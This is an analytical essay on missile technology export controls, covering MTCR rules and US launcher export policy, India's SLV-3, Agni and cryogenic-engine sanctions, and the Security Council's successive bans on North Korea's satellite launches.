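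If two countries order the same rocket stage for the same kind of launcher, the Guidelines' presumption of denial applies to both. If only one gets the stage, the reason is the supplier's opinion of the buyer, not the wording of the Guidelines.

### A suppliers' club?

One complaint about the MTCR is that countries that already have rockets decide who else may have them. Even Karako, who thinks the regime worked well in its early years, calls it a "small cartel of like-minded nations". The founders made sure it didn't disturb their existing arrangements, such as American sales of submarine-launched missiles to the United Kingdom and cooperation within the European Space Agency.

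Joining is difficult because every existing member must agree. Members turned down China, which applied in 2004, over concern that Chinese firms were still supplying missile programmes such as North Korea's. Italy blocked India in 2015, but India joined the next year. The United States has expected most new members to give up missiles above the threshold of a 500 kg payload and 300 km range, although it made exceptions for Ukraine and South Korea. It doesn't expect this of the recognized nuclear-weapon states, which include three of the founders.

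In reply, the MTCR says its members are careful with launchers because launchers and missiles share technology, which creates a real danger of spreading missiles. On paper, the rules also treat all countries alike. They apply to exports to "any destination", so membership gives a country no right to buy, and any state is welcome to follow the Guidelines. Israel, Romania and Slovakia have pledged to follow them without joining.

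This explains why suppliers control launchers, but it doesn't remove the inequality. A country that follows the Guidelines from outside accepts limits on its own exports and gets no vote on changes to the list. The rules also restrict imports that a newcomer may badly need but a country that already builds launchers hardly does. The stronger defence is that any rule that slows the spread of a technology favours those who already have it. Whether that is acceptable depends on how well the controls work and whether newcomers have another way to get their satellites into orbit.

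### The stricter American rule

Members have applied the same text very differently. Wilson and Swope write that the United States turned the presumption of denial into a "policy of denial", but friendly countries never did. The United States also declined to encourage any launcher programme begun after 1987, even in another member state.

Breaking Defense's *New Biden MTCR policy will free long-range missile tech, space launcher sales* specifies that Washington barred launcher sales to all fellow members except India and the six countries that had founded the regime with the United States. India received its exception in 2005, before it joined. The ban covered 27 of the 34 other members. Even exempt countries could be refused. A former official told Breaking Defense that the United States had refused to sell stages for liquid-fuel launchers to the United Kingdom, a founder, and to Australia,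 while helping both to acquire nuclear-powered submarines under the AUKUS defence pact.

Pranay Vaddi and Ola Craft, who had both served on the National Security Council staff, write in CSIS's *Revising Missile Controls Is Necessary to Help Allies* that many companies didn't apply for licences because they expected long reviews and refusals, and so thought applying would be a waste of money. A count of refused licences would therefore understate how much trade the policy prevented.

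South Korea, an American ally and an MTCR member since 2001, turned to Russia for launcher technology. Vaddi and Craft partly blame US policy. Russia was also an MTCR member, so two governments following the same Guidelines treated the same customer in opposite ways. The episode supports the argument that American refusals sometimes shifted a sale to another supplier rather than preventing it. It is weaker evidence that the old policy was wrong overall, and most of the detailed criticism comes from former officials who wanted the policy changed.

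### The memorandum of January 2025

President Biden signed a new policy on missile technology exports on 3 January 2025, less than three weeks before he left office. The memorandum is classified, according to Defense Daily's *Biden Memo Offers More Flexibility for Launch Vehicles, UAS*, so the main public account is a White House fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Introduces New Guidance for Missile Technology Exports* (2025). Under the policy, officials consider exports of Category I launcher technology case by case for "select and vetted" partners, for both government and commercial programmes. Breaking Defense reported that this ended the old bar on most members. The presumption of denial remains, but Vaddi and Craft add that licensing officials now have guidance on when a sale can overcome it.

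The memorandum also separates launchers from missiles in a way the MTCR text does not. The United States kept its general policy of not helping countries outside the MTCR acquire Category I military missiles, but the fact sheet expressly excludes launchers from that policy. A trusted non-member could therefore receive help with a launcher even though it would normally be refused help with a missile of similar power.

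The fact sheet still rules out supplying "complete production facilities" that have everything needed to make a Category I system independently. The MTCR ban on production facilities has no qualifier like "complete", so the fact sheet's wording might leave room to supply part of a production line. The White House maintains that its policy is consistent with the Guidelines. Without the classified text, outsiders can't tell whether officials intend to allow such exports.

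Henry Sokolski, who ran Pentagon non-proliferation policy under President George H. W. Bush, accepted that a government may choose to share missile technology with its friends, but he objected to calling that non-proliferation. Vaddi and Craft reply that allies with strong conventional missiles will feel less need for nuclear weapons. That is a serious argument for selling missiles, but a weaker one for selling launchers, which do little to defend a country. Their main arguments for selling launchers are that trusted partners could put more satellites into orbit for shared military use, and that American firms would otherwise lose business.

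### What Washington has done since

The Trump administration has moved faster on drones, which the MTCR also covers. The United States had been asking its partners to relax the drone rules since 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025). In July 2020 it began treating some slower Category I drones as Category II on its own. State Department spokesperson Ortagus (2020) called this an exercise of "national discretion" in *Trump Administration Approves Updated Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Export Policy*. On 15 September 2025 the department went further and said it would review drone exports much as it reviews sales of fighter aircraft, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*.

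That decision did not cover launchers. But GovCon Exec, a trade publication, reported that the decision complemented the changes under Biden's January policy, officially National Security Memorandum 28. This suggests that the new administration had kept the memorandum in force. It is less clear whether officials were using it. In his assessment of the September change, Karako of CSIS doubted that the government had meaningfully put the January policy into practice, and Wilson and Swope had complained in March that nobody outside government knew which countries qualified.

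On 20 August 2026 President Trump issued a new space transport policy, replacing one from 2013. The White House's *The National Space Transportation Policy* (2026) gives the State and Commerce Departments 120 days, until 18 December 2026, to update export controls so that American firms can sell more launch technology to "allies and partners". They must then repeat the update every two years. The departments have considerable freedom, since they need only make changes that are "appropriate" and consistent with non-proliferation. The policy also doesn't name the allies, as the Canadian outlet SpaceQ noted.

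In CSIS's *(Still) Awaiting Launch*, Wilson welcomed the order but wrote that earlier high-level changes remained "largely unimplemented" in the regulations companies must follow. The two departments had published draft space export rules in 2024 but still hadn't completed them. Industry had criticized the State Department's draft for setting limits that took little account of what foreign competitors already sold.

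Wilson and Swope want to go beyond licensing reform and change the MTCR itself. They propose that it treat commercial launchers for allies without weapons of mass destruction separately from ballistic missiles, and liquid-fuel launchers separately from solid-fuel ones. The distinction by fuel has a good technical basis, but it would need some care because storable liquid propellants also suit missiles. The larger obstacle is political, since changes to the MTCR need consensus and Russia is a member. If the members could not agree, Wilson and Swope would have the United States announce its own interpretation, as it has already done for drones.

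## Did India's satellite launcher become a missile?

India used part of its satellite launcher in a missile. In July 1980 the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) put a small satellite into orbit on its own rocket, the SLV-3. Nine years later India tested the Agni, a ballistic missile with the same first stage and the same chief designer. In 1991 ISRO ordered a much more advanced engine from Moscow for a heavier launcher, and the United States largely succeeded in stopping the sale. This set the launcher back considerably but had no visible effect on the missile.

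### One motor, two rockets

In 1970 Vikram Sarabhai, ISRO's first chairman, said that India would begin with "a satellite launcher of the Scout type" and then build larger ones for communications satellites. The Scout was a small American rocket, and Sarabhai planned the SLV-3 as India's equivalent. Mistry (2001) writes in *The Geostrategic Implications of India’s Space Program* that ISRO's early leaders opposed military uses of the SLV-3, but they knew it had some. In July 1974, two months after India's first nuclear test and five years before the SLV-3 first flew, ISRO's director Satish Dhawan told a parliamentary committee that India could produce medium-range missiles with its own solid fuel and guidance.

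In July 1983 the government began a programme to develop five missiles at a defence laboratory in Hyderabad. A. P. J. Abdul Kalam, who had headed the SLV-3 project, left ISRO to direct it, and about a dozen ISRO scientists went with him. For the Agni, Kalam took the SLV-3's first stage and put a liquid-fuel stage on top. That second stage owed little to the space programme. It came from the Prithvi, a short-range missile also among the five, whose propulsion derived from a Soviet anti-aircraft missile.

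| | SLV-3 launcher | Agni-1 missile | Agni-2 missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| First flight | August 1979 (failed) | May 1989 | April 1999 |
| Length | 23 m | 21 m | 21 m |
| Weight | 18 tonnes | 16 tonnes | 16 tonnes |
| First stage | 9-tonne solid motor | 9-tonne solid motor | 9-tonne solid motor |
| Upper stages | Three, solid fuel | One 3-tonne stage, liquid fuel | One 4-tonne stage, solid fuel |
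| Payload | 35 kg to an orbit 300 km up | 1,000 kg over 1,500 km | 1,000 kg over 2,000 km |

Mistry compiled most of these figures and warns that some may be imprecise, but the difference in payload is too large to be an error. The Agni-1 weighed slightly less than the launcher and carried almost 30 times as much, because a range of 1,500 km requires less than half of orbital speed. It also needed only two stages instead of four.

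The Agni was slow to develop, even with a ready-made motor. It first flew almost six years after the missile programme began, and its second flight, in 1992, failed. The government stopped testing after a third flight in 1994, suspended the project in 1996, and revived it only after the nuclear tests of 1998. By 1999 the space agency, ISRO, was itself making the solid second stage of the Agni-2.

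The two programmes also shared a production line. ISRO's next important launcher, the Polar Satellite Launch Vehicle (PSLV), used six of the nine-tonne motors as boosters on each flight, enough for the first stages of six Agnis. Regular satellite launches gave the motors' makers steady practice in making them.

The PSLV as a whole would have made a poor missile. Mistry estimated that a weapon using its first two stages would weigh some 170 tonnes, while most ICBMs of similar capability weigh less than 100. The boosters strapped to its sides also made it too wide to move by truck or rail. India's missile designers used a motor from the small launcher and nothing from the PSLV, although Mistry expected them to use parts of it later.

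### What came from abroad

A few months after the Agni test, Gary Milhollin, director of the Wisconsin Project, argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that foreign space agencies had made the missile possible. His article, *India's Missiles* (1989), begins with the American sounding rocket that opened India's Thumba launch site in November 1963. Kalam trained in the United States for four months in 1963–64 and visited the NASA centres that had conceived the Scout and were flying it. In 1965 India asked NASA what an Indian version would cost and how long it would take. NASA replied that the State Department would have to decide on any technology transfer, but it sent India reports on the Scout's design, which was unclassified.

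West Germany gave more help in the following decade. Its aerospace agency tested a model of the SLV-3's first stage in a wind tunnel in 1974–75, trained Indian scientists to make heat-resistant composites and designed a complete rocket test facility for them. France licensed a sounding rocket and a large liquid-fuel engine, the Viking, to India.

Indian accounts confirm much of this. Sarabhai named the Scout as his model, and the Indian magazine Frontline lists the French licences and French help in setting up test facilities for solid motors. Indian officials objected more to the conclusions foreigners drew than to these facts. Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi called the Agni "an R&D vehicle, not a weapons system", and lower-ranking officials said the test was meant to try out a "domestically developed heat shield". Milhollin traced India's skill with heat-shield materials to the German training.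 Both accounts could be true, since engineers can learn a method abroad and then use it to design their own part.

The Wisconsin Project's *Indian Missiles* later went further and called the SLV-3 a "carbon copy" of the Scout. The resemblance is close, since both rockets were 23 metres long, with four solid-fuel stages and a payload of around 40 kg. But ISRO could not learn how to cast a nine-tonne motor from design reports, and it did not get its version into orbit until 1980.

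Milhollin had much weaker evidence for his claim about guidance. From 1981 India and West Germany worked on a computer that would let a payload navigate without signals from the ground, while India developed a similar computer for its own rockets. The two projects reached the same stages at the same time and apparently used the same Motorola microprocessor. Milhollin concluded that the Agni very probably "owes its brain to German engineering". But India had not described the missile's guidance system, so he was inferring its origin from what Indian engineers had studied. The shared chip is weak evidence, because Motorola sold it commercially. If he was right, West Germany may have broken the MTCR's rules, since the joint project was still running in 1989.

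Milhollin also read too much into India's motives. He found it suspicious that the 1965 request came from Homi Bhabha, the head of India's Atomic Energy Commission. But the space programme belonged to that commission until 1972, so a request for an ordinary satellite launcher would have come from the same office. He also dismissed the SLV-3's satellites as little more than flight monitors, but that is normal for a country's first launcher, and ISRO went on to build the larger rockets that Sarabhai had described. Foreign help did end up in a missile, but the record doesn't show that the SLV-3 began as a missile project.

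### The contract with Glavkosmos

The PSLV could not lift India's two-tonne communications satellites to the high orbits they needed. The simplest solution was to replace its top two stages with a single cryogenic stage, which burns liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen. The Wire's *Why ISRO’s New Engine and Mk III Rocket Are Reasons to Forget* gives an exhaust speed of 4.55 km per second for these propellants, compared with 3.42 km per second for a common pair of storable propellants. ISRO called the new rocket the Geosynchronous Satellite Launch Vehicle (GSLV).

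In the mid-1970s a French company offered ISRO its hydrogen engine for 10 million rupees, according to a history by two former ISRO officials cited in Frontline. ISRO declined because it wanted its engineers to concentrate on the Viking engine. About ten years later the French price was 10 billion rupees. Japan refused to sell, and talks with the United States failed. ISRO estimated that developing an engine from scratch would take 15 years and that importing one would cut this to six, so it turned to Moscow.

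In January 1991 Glavkosmos, the Soviet Union's commercial space agency, agreed to supply two finished stages and the technology to make more, for 2.35 billion rupees (about $128 million). The engine dated from the abandoned Soviet Moon rocket and had never flown. Two months earlier the United States had amended its export laws to require sanctions for trade that broke the MTCR's rules. S. Chandrashekhar, an official at ISRO headquarters, warned his colleagues that sanctions were inevitable and that the crumbling Soviet Union would give in to American pressure. The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026) quotes him as later saying that "no one in ISRO was willing to listen to me".

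He was right about the rules. The stage held about 12 tonnes of propellant. At an exhaust speed of 4.55 km per second, that gives a total impulse of about 55 million newton-seconds, 50 times the level at which an engine falls into Category I.

On 11 May 1992 the United States barred Glavkosmos and ISRO for two years from receiving American exports, selling to the United States or getting US government contracts. Neither Russia, which had inherited the contract, nor India belonged to the MTCR. *Missile Technology Sale Draws US Sanctions* (Scherr, 1992) quotes Richard Boucher, the State Department's deputy spokesman, as saying there was "no way to draw the line between peaceful and non-peaceful purposes", so controls had to depend on the technology.

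Russia at first resisted, and President Boris Yeltsin said on a visit to Delhi that he saw no reason to stop the supply, according to Down To Earth's *Ban without teeth*. In June 1993 the Clinton administration warned Russia of further sanctions and also offered it contracts worth "billions", including the right to launch American commercial satellites. The Los Angeles Times' *Russia to Scale Back Missile Technology Sale to India* (1993) reported that the two governments reached a deal on 15 July. Russia could still ship engines but would withhold the know-how and the production equipment. The next day a Russian official in Moscow gave India's ambassador a paper that invoked force majeure, the contract clause for events outside a party's control.

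Russia did well out of the bargain. The United States agreed to buy $400 million of goods and services for the International Space Station over four years, about three times the value of the Indian contract, and let Russia launch nine commercial satellites to high orbit by 2000. Russia also promised to follow the MTCR's rules and joined in 1995. In *Russia's Missile Industry and U.S. Nonproliferation Options* (1998), Victor Mizin, a Russian foreign ministry lawyer, confirms that the Indian sale helped push Russia into the regime.

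India received four finished stages and two mock-ups for the original price and bought three more stages at $3 million each. If $3 million was near the normal price, the two stages in the first contract accounted for only about 5 per cent of its value, and nearly all the rest was for the know-how.

### Would the engine have helped a missile?

ISRO's chairman, U. R. Rao, responded to the sanctions by saying that no country used cryogenic engines in missiles. Liquid hydrogen boils at −253 °C, so it is even harder than liquid oxygen to store in a missile kept ready for launch. Ghoshal points out in *India's GSLV Mark III* that a hydrogen-fuelled ICBM would make little sense for a country already building long-range missiles with solid fuel.

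Supporters of the ban had two answers. One was that fitting a new stage to a rocket would also help with long-range missiles. ISRO still had something to learn about this, since delayed ignition and disturbances during stage separation had contributed to several of its launch failures. But S. Ramakrishnan, a former head of ISRO's liquid-propulsion centre, says in Frontline's *Russian route* (2014) that the Russians were to supply only the propulsion hardware, and ISRO had to develop the control systems itself. He may have been describing the revised contract. If the first one was similar, India would have learned less from it about combining stages than the Americans feared.

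The other answer was that India might use the engine in a missile anyway. Richard Speier, the historian of the MTCR negotiations, cited reports of a planned Indian ICBM with solid lower stages from the PSLV and possibly a Russian cryogenic stage on top. Yet he concedes in *U.S. Space Aid to India* that such a missile would take a long time to prepare and would probably not survive an attack. It would weigh up to 275 tonnes, about three times as much as the largest American or Russian ICBM. A government could build such a missile, but India had little reason to.

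Rao's objection is therefore a strong argument about the danger, but it doesn't show that the United States misapplied the rules, which cover large rocket engines whatever fuel they use.

The settlement didn't follow Boucher's reasoning. Washington allowed the transfer of seven finished stages, which were as objectionable as the two in the original contract if only the technology mattered. It also set three conditions for lifting the sanctions on ISRO. A minister described them to India's upper house in Rajya Sabha's *US Pre-conditions on ISRO* (1994). One was a promise to use the stages only for launching satellites on the GSLV, although Boucher had called that kind of distinction by purpose impossible. The Indian government replied that the contract already contained adequate assurances of civilian use.

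In practice, the negotiators distinguished between buying a product and learning to make it, much as the MTCR treats factories more strictly than finished rockets. This distinction was more sensible than the official explanation, because outsiders can count seven stages and watch each one fly.

### What the delay cost

ISRO had planned to fly the GSLV in 1995–96, but it first flew in April 2001, with a Russian stage that was heavier and less efficient than expected. The rocket carried a 1.5-tonne satellite instead of the intended 2.5 tonnes. Frontline counts only two of the six flights with Russian stages as successful and blames the Russian hardware for two of the four failures. India continued to pay foreign companies to launch most of its large communications satellites.

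An Indian-made engine took far longer. Rao told The Hindu in July 1993 that one would be ready to fly in about four years, while his engineers privately said ten. The government approved the project in April 1994 with a budget of 3.35 billion rupees, or $108 million, nearly as much as the whole Russian contract. The first engine caught fire less than 14 seconds into its first ground test in February 2000. The first flight, in April 2010, failed when a hydrogen pump malfunctioned. ISRO first flew the engine successfully on 5 January 2014, almost 20 years after the project began.

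It is hard to say how much of this delay was due to the American intervention. ISRO had forecast an Indian-made stage six years after the contract was signed, in early 1997, so by that forecast the loss was about 17 years. But ISRO's forecasts for this engine were consistently too optimistic, and building it with Russian instruction would probably also have taken longer than six years.

ISRO's own decisions added to the delay. After its study team recommended an Indian engine in 1983, the agency spent years deciding whether to build an engine or buy one. It then dropped its own design to copy the Russian one, which feeds the exhaust from the pump turbine into the main combustion chamber. This saves fuel but makes it hard to test the parts separately. For the next engine, ISRO returned to a simpler cycle that discards the turbine exhaust, partly because engineers could then test the main parts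 in parallel.

Mistry's 2001 judgment that the sanctions "did not significantly affect ISRO activity" now seems to understate their effect. The loss of know-how set back the heavy launcher, the GSLV, but the Agni missile did not depend on it. The Agni-2 burned solid fuel in both stages and flew two years before the first GSLV.

### From sanctioned buyer to member

The sanctions on ISRO were meant to last two years, but the United States imposed new ones after India's nuclear tests of 1998. It began easing its restrictions in 2004, when it took ISRO's headquarters off the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign organizations to which exports need a special licence. It later removed ISRO's main rocket centres too. In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed on closer cooperation in space, including launches. That year the United States also exempted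 India from its general refusal to sell launchers. India joined the MTCR in June 2016.

India's rockets were more capable in 2005 than in 1992. India had since tested nuclear weapons again, flown the Agni-2 missile and put its first GSLV launchers into service. If the danger lay in the technology, the case for refusal had grown stronger.

India had changed its position on its own exports. In 1994 Washington asked it to adopt controls that matched the MTCR's, and the Indian government called them "adhoc and discriminatory". In 2005 it agreed to follow them. This was a real concession, since the regime exists to restrain suppliers, but it can't be the whole explanation. Speier pointed out that the United States had recently sanctioned several Indian firms and individuals for supplying sensitive goods to Iran.

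American priorities had changed more. *The Wire* quotes an Indian analyst who attributes the new partnership to "emerging geopolitical dynamics in the Asia-Pacific", presumably meaning China above all. Robert Blackwill, Bush's first ambassador in Delhi, held that an alliance with India mattered more than what some had called "theological" worries about proliferation. On this view, India was a friend whose missiles were no longer a problem for Washington to solve.

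Refusing to share technology with India could also achieve less than before. According to NTI's *India Missile Overview*, four decades of investment at home have made India's missile industry almost immune to lasting disruption by export controls. Speier rejected this argument in 2006. He thought India could still use foreign help to make its missiles lighter, more accurate and more reliable, and that friendship with India might not outlast a change of government. He also predicted that India would use space technology to build an ICBM, either directly through the PSLV or indirectly through the Agni. India has since developed an ICBM, the Agni-V, from the missile family that began with the SLV-3's motor.

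ISRO may buy Russian engines again. The Week's *Russia may possibly fuel ISRO’s semi‑cryogenic rocket engines* (2026) describes a plan to fit India's largest launcher with the RD-191, which burns kerosene with liquid oxygen and has more than 25 times the thrust of the engine that led to the sanctions. Both countries now belong to the MTCR, whose presumption of denial still formally applies to the sale.

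## Why did the Security Council ban North Korea's satellite launches?

The UN Security Council banned North Korea's satellite launches because the rockets would also help the country build long-range missiles, which could carry the nuclear weapons it was testing. The ban applied even if the satellites were real. In 2009 the American ambassador accepted that the payload was probably real and still called the launch a violation. The dispute over India concerned what other countries could sell it, but here the Council forbade a state to fly its own rocket. The Council needed several resolutions to do this because the early ones mentioned only missiles. The same omission caused problems for two deals between North Korea and the United States.

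### The flight of August 1998

On 31 August 1998 North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan without warning. Four days later its state media announced that the rocket had put a satellite into orbit, where it was broadcasting patriotic songs. No other country could find the satellite. American officials first described the flight as a missile test, then concluded that North Korea had tried to orbit a very small satellite and failed. Both descriptions were partly right. The rocket, which outsiders call the Taepodong-1, had a first stage based on the Nodong missile and a second based on the smaller Scud.

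The route made the flight more alarming. Launchers often fly east to gain speed from the Earth's rotation, about 0.35 km per second at North Korea's latitude. An eastward path from North Korea's east coast crosses Japan.

The Council responded only with a press statement expressing "concern", according to the Arms Control Association's *Security Council Condemns NK Missile Tests*. Eight years later, the UN Security Council (2006) referred to the flight as that of "an object propelled by a missile", which left open what the object was.

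### An offer to launch the satellites abroad

In September 1999, after talks in Berlin, North Korea agreed to suspend long-range missile tests while negotiations continued, and the United States promised to ease some sanctions. The following July, President Vladimir Putin visited Pyongyang and reported that Kim Jong Il, North Korea's leader, had offered to give up his missile programme if other countries launched his satellites. In August Kim told South Korean media executives that he had been joking, but his diplomats kept discussing the offer with the Americans.

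The idea was that other countries would launch satellites for North Korea from outside its territory, so it could use satellites without needing its own rockets. In return, North Korea would stop exporting missiles and developing long-range ones. In October 2000 it told Washington that it would launch no long-range missiles "of any kind" while the talks continued. That wording left less room for an exception for satellite launches, though it didn't mention satellites. Later that month Secretary of State Madeleine Albright watched a stadium display in Pyongyang that depicted the 1998 rocket. Kim told her that this had been North Korea's first satellite launch and would be its last.

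The two sides never agreed on which missiles the deal would cover. The Americans wanted limits close to the MTCR's threshold of 500 kg and 300 km, which would have covered the Nodongs that North Korea had already deployed. They also wanted a way to check compliance. Talks in Kuala Lumpur in November settled neither point, and President Clinton decided not to travel to Pyongyang to finish the deal. Wendy Sherman, his adviser on North Korea, later wrote that a deal had been very close. The incoming Bush administration thought the inspection problem was far from solved and did not resume the talks.

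The offer was a useful but imperfect test of North Korea's motives. A government that only wanted satellite pictures or communications would have lost little by accepting. South Korea has bought such launches, including one on an American Falcon 9 for the last of its five military reconnaissance satellites (NK News, *Seoul places fifth and final spy satellite in orbit*, 2025). But South Korea also builds its own launchers, so wanting a launcher does not prove that a government wants missiles.

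### From "ballistic missile" to "any launch"

On 5 July 2006 North Korea fired seven missiles, one of them a new long-range rocket that failed within a minute. Japan wanted a resolution that could lead to sanctions, while China and Russia at first preferred a non-binding statement. The compromise was UN Security Council *Resolution 1695* (2006), which condemned the launches and demanded that North Korea suspend all activity related to its ballistic missile programme. The *Security Council Compendium* (2006) points out that the resolution did not invoke Chapter VII, the part of the UN Charter that lets the Council impose sanctions when it finds a threat to peace.

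No one had to argue that time about whether North Korea was launching satellites or missiles. Daily NK's *Security Council Unanimously Backs Resolution against N.K.Missile Launch* reports that the country's own ambassador, Pak Gil-yon, promised to continue "missile launch exercises".

North Korea tested its first nuclear device on 9 October 2006. Five days later, the UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 1718* (2006) under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, demanding that North Korea not conduct any further nuclear test or "launch of a ballistic missile".

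North Korea took the law into account when preparing its next launch. In March 2009 it joined the Outer Space Treaty, announced that it would launch a communications satellite, and warned ships and aircraft to avoid the areas where the stages would fall. The Unha-2 rocket flew on 5 April but put nothing into orbit. In *US Permanent Representative Rice on UN Presidential Statement on North Korea*, Rice (2009) gave the American view that the rocket had probably carried "a failed satellite" but that the launch had still violated resolution 1718 because it used ballistic missile technology.

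The existing text only partly supported her. A launcher carrying a satellite isn't a ballistic missile in the ordinary sense, since its payload isn't meant to come down on a target. But resolution 1718 had also ordered North Korea to suspend all activities related to its missile programme, and a rocket built from missile engines could fall under that order. The Council's president read out a statement, agreed by all 15 members, that the launch contravened the resolution.

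Reporters asked Rice whether such a statement was legally binding. She replied that the United States regarded presidential statements as binding in general, and that this one added to sanctions already in force under Chapter VII. Her second point was stronger, because Council members can extend sanctions that already bind all states, whereas many governments treat a presidential statement on its own as a political document.

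After North Korea's second nuclear test on 25 May 2009, the UN Security Council improved the wording. In *Resolution 1874* (2009), the Council demanded that North Korea not conduct "any launch using ballistic missile technology", so the ban no longer depended on the payload or purpose. The change suggests that members saw a weakness in the earlier text, although the Council may simply have wanted to spell out what it thought it had already banned.

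| Text | Wording on launches | Legal form |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution 1695, July 2006 | Suspend all ballistic missile activities | Demand, without Chapter VII |
| Resolution 1718, October 2006 | No "launch of a ballistic missile" | Demand under Chapter VII |
| Resolution 1874, June 2009 | No "launch using ballistic missile technology" | Demand under Chapter VII |
| President's statement, April 2012 | As in 2009, including anything called a satellite launch | Statement, not a resolution |
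| Resolution 2087, January 2013 | As in 2009, with a new reference to the freedom of space | Demand, without Chapter VII |
| Resolution 2270, March 2016 | North Korea "shall not" conduct such launches or cooperate with other states on them | Decision under Chapter VII |

North Korea could also have argued that the ban on launches was not binding because the Council had phrased it as a demand, not a decision. Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, member states agree to carry out the Council's "decisions". In resolution 1874, the Council decided that North Korea must suspend its missile programme, but only demanded that it stop launches using missile technology. Most readers would take a demand under Chapter VII as binding too. The Council removed the doubt in resolution 2094 of March 2013, when it decided that North Korea "shall not" conduct such launches.

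### The agreement of 29 February 2012

On 29 February 2012 the United States and North Korea announced a deal in separate statements. North Korea would suspend nuclear tests, long-range missile launches and uranium enrichment at its Yongbyon nuclear site. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, international inspectors would return to Yongbyon and the United States would provide 240,000 tons of food aid. North Korea added in its statement that the suspension would last only while talks were productive, and neither country's statement mentioned satellites.

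Just over two weeks later, North Korea announced that it would launch an Earth-observation satellite in April to mark the hundredth birthday of its founder, Kim Il Sung. The Pentagon immediately objected that the launch would violate UN resolutions, as SatNews' *Department of Defense… Satellite Launch Would Be A Destabilizer* (2012) reported.

American officials claimed that their negotiators had told the North Koreans plainly that a satellite launch would break the agreement. North Korea's foreign ministry claimed that its negotiators had insisted throughout the talks that a pause in missile launches did not cover satellite launches. Both accounts may be true, since the two sides could have stated their positions and then left the question out of the text because settling it would have meant losing the deal.

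The Americans had less excuse for leaving it out, because they could have copied the phrase the Council used to solve the same drafting problem in 2009. They may have thought the phrase unnecessary, since resolution 1874 already banned the launch whatever the two governments agreed. But the resolution did not make the launch a breach of the February agreement, so North Korea could still say it was keeping that agreement. North Korea's good faith is also doubtful. A new launch site and a large rocket take many months to prepare, so the government had probably planned the launch before it made the agreement.

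Washington suspended the food aid before the launch on 13 April, which failed. According to UN News' *Security Council strongly condemns DPR Korea’s satellite launch attempt* (2012), the rocket flew for less than two minutes before it exploded and fell into the sea.

Three days later the Council met for four minutes to hear a new presidential statement. The United Nations' *Security Council Condemns Democratic People’s Republic of Korea’s Satellite Launch* (2012) reproduces the text, in which the Council explicitly named satellite launches for the first time. The statement called any launch using ballistic missile technology a serious violation, "even if characterized as a satellite launch or space launch vehicle". Snyder, in *A Tough UN Presidential Statement and North Korea’s Defiant Response*, notes that North Korea rejected the statement within a day. North Korea also declared that it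 was no longer bound by the February agreement, so the inspectors never returned to Yongbyon and the United States lost its best chance in years to see the enrichment plant there.

### The freedom of space and the authority of the Council

North Korea tried again on 12 December 2012, and this time its Unha-3 rocket put a satellite into orbit. The satellite weighed about 200 pounds (90 kg), according to Crook's *United States supports new security council sanctions following North Korean missile launch*. Kim Jong Un, who had succeeded his father a year earlier, said the launch showed an "unshakeable stand" on the right to use space, as quoted in Security Council Report's *February 2013 Monthly Forecast* (2013).

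The right to launch satellites comes from Article I of the Outer Space Treaty, which lets all states explore and use space without discrimination. The Security Council answered North Korea's appeal to this right in the preamble of *Resolution 2087* (2013). It recognized that all states are free to use space, but counted its own restrictions as part of the international law they must follow. Unlike the Council's 2012 statement, the resolution's demands did not use the word "satellite" and referred only to launches using ballistic missile technology.

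The Council had the better legal case, partly because of the treaty North Korea relied on, the Outer Space Treaty. Article III of that treaty requires states to conduct their space activities in accordance with international law, including the UN Charter. The Charter requires members to carry out the Council's decisions, and under its Article 103, Charter obligations prevail over obligations under any other agreement. Article 103 fits this dispute imperfectly, because the Outer Space Treaty permits satellite launches but does not require them, so North Korea could obey the Council without breaking the treaty.

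The Council also restricts many activities that would otherwise be lawful. In 2016, for example, it limited North Korea's sales of coal and iron, although neither is a weapon.

North Korea's stronger complaint was that the ban was unfair. *Letter dated 24 January 2013* (Sin, 2013) conveyed a foreign ministry statement that ballistic missile technology was "the only means for launching satellites", and that the countries that launched most of them knew this very well. This was an exaggeration if it meant that every launcher is a disguised missile, but it was correct about the ban's effect, because the Council's wording left North Korea no lawful way to launch a satellite itself.

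The ministry also accused the United States of "brigandish logic" for reasoning that any North Korean launcher could become a missile threatening American territory. This was a reasonable summary of the American position. The Council defended singling out North Korea by pointing to its conduct. By then the country had announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested two nuclear devices. The ministry weakened North Korea's claim to a purely peaceful programme by promising, in the same letter, to strengthen the country's nuclear deterrent in response to a resolution about a satellite. North Korea conducted a third nuclear test in February 2013.

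In Resolution 2087, the Council also froze the assets of North Korea's space agency, the Korean Committee for Space Technology, along with those of the head of its satellite control centre and the manager of the Sohae launch site on the west coast. The annex gives the two launches of 2012 as the reason for these listings, whereas it lists several trading firms for their involvement in arms sales or missile procurement.

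North Korea launched another satellite on 7 February 2016, a month after its fourth nuclear test. The United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Fresh Sanctions on Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2016) contains the text of resolution 2270, which banned sales of rocket kerosene to North Korea. The resolution also prohibited any technical cooperation between North Korea and other states on launches using missile technology, even if the launches were described as satellite launches. That probably rules out the solution discussed in 2000, because a foreign launch company's engineers would have to work with the satellite's builders to fit it to the rocket. The Council would most likely have to approve an exception before anyone could make that offer again.

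### What the Unha-3 was good for

The South Korean navy recovered large pieces of the Unha-3's first stage from the Yellow Sea, including tanks and engine parts, which gave outsiders their first close look at the rocket. The stage had four Nodong engines and four small steering engines. It burned a kerosene-based fuel with nitric acid, which crews can store, unlike liquid oxygen. Some of the welding was rough. Investigators also found foreign sensors and electronic parts, most of them ordinary commercial goods that MTCR members did not control.

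South Korean officials took the use of nitric acid as a sign that the rocket was really a missile, since established space powers tend to prefer liquid oxygen. They estimated that it could carry a warhead of 500 to 600 kg more than 10,000 km. Their estimate of the rocket's capability was plausible, but their inference about its purpose was much weaker. North Korea had years of experience with Nodong engines and their propellants, so it would probably have used them in a genuine satellite launcher too.

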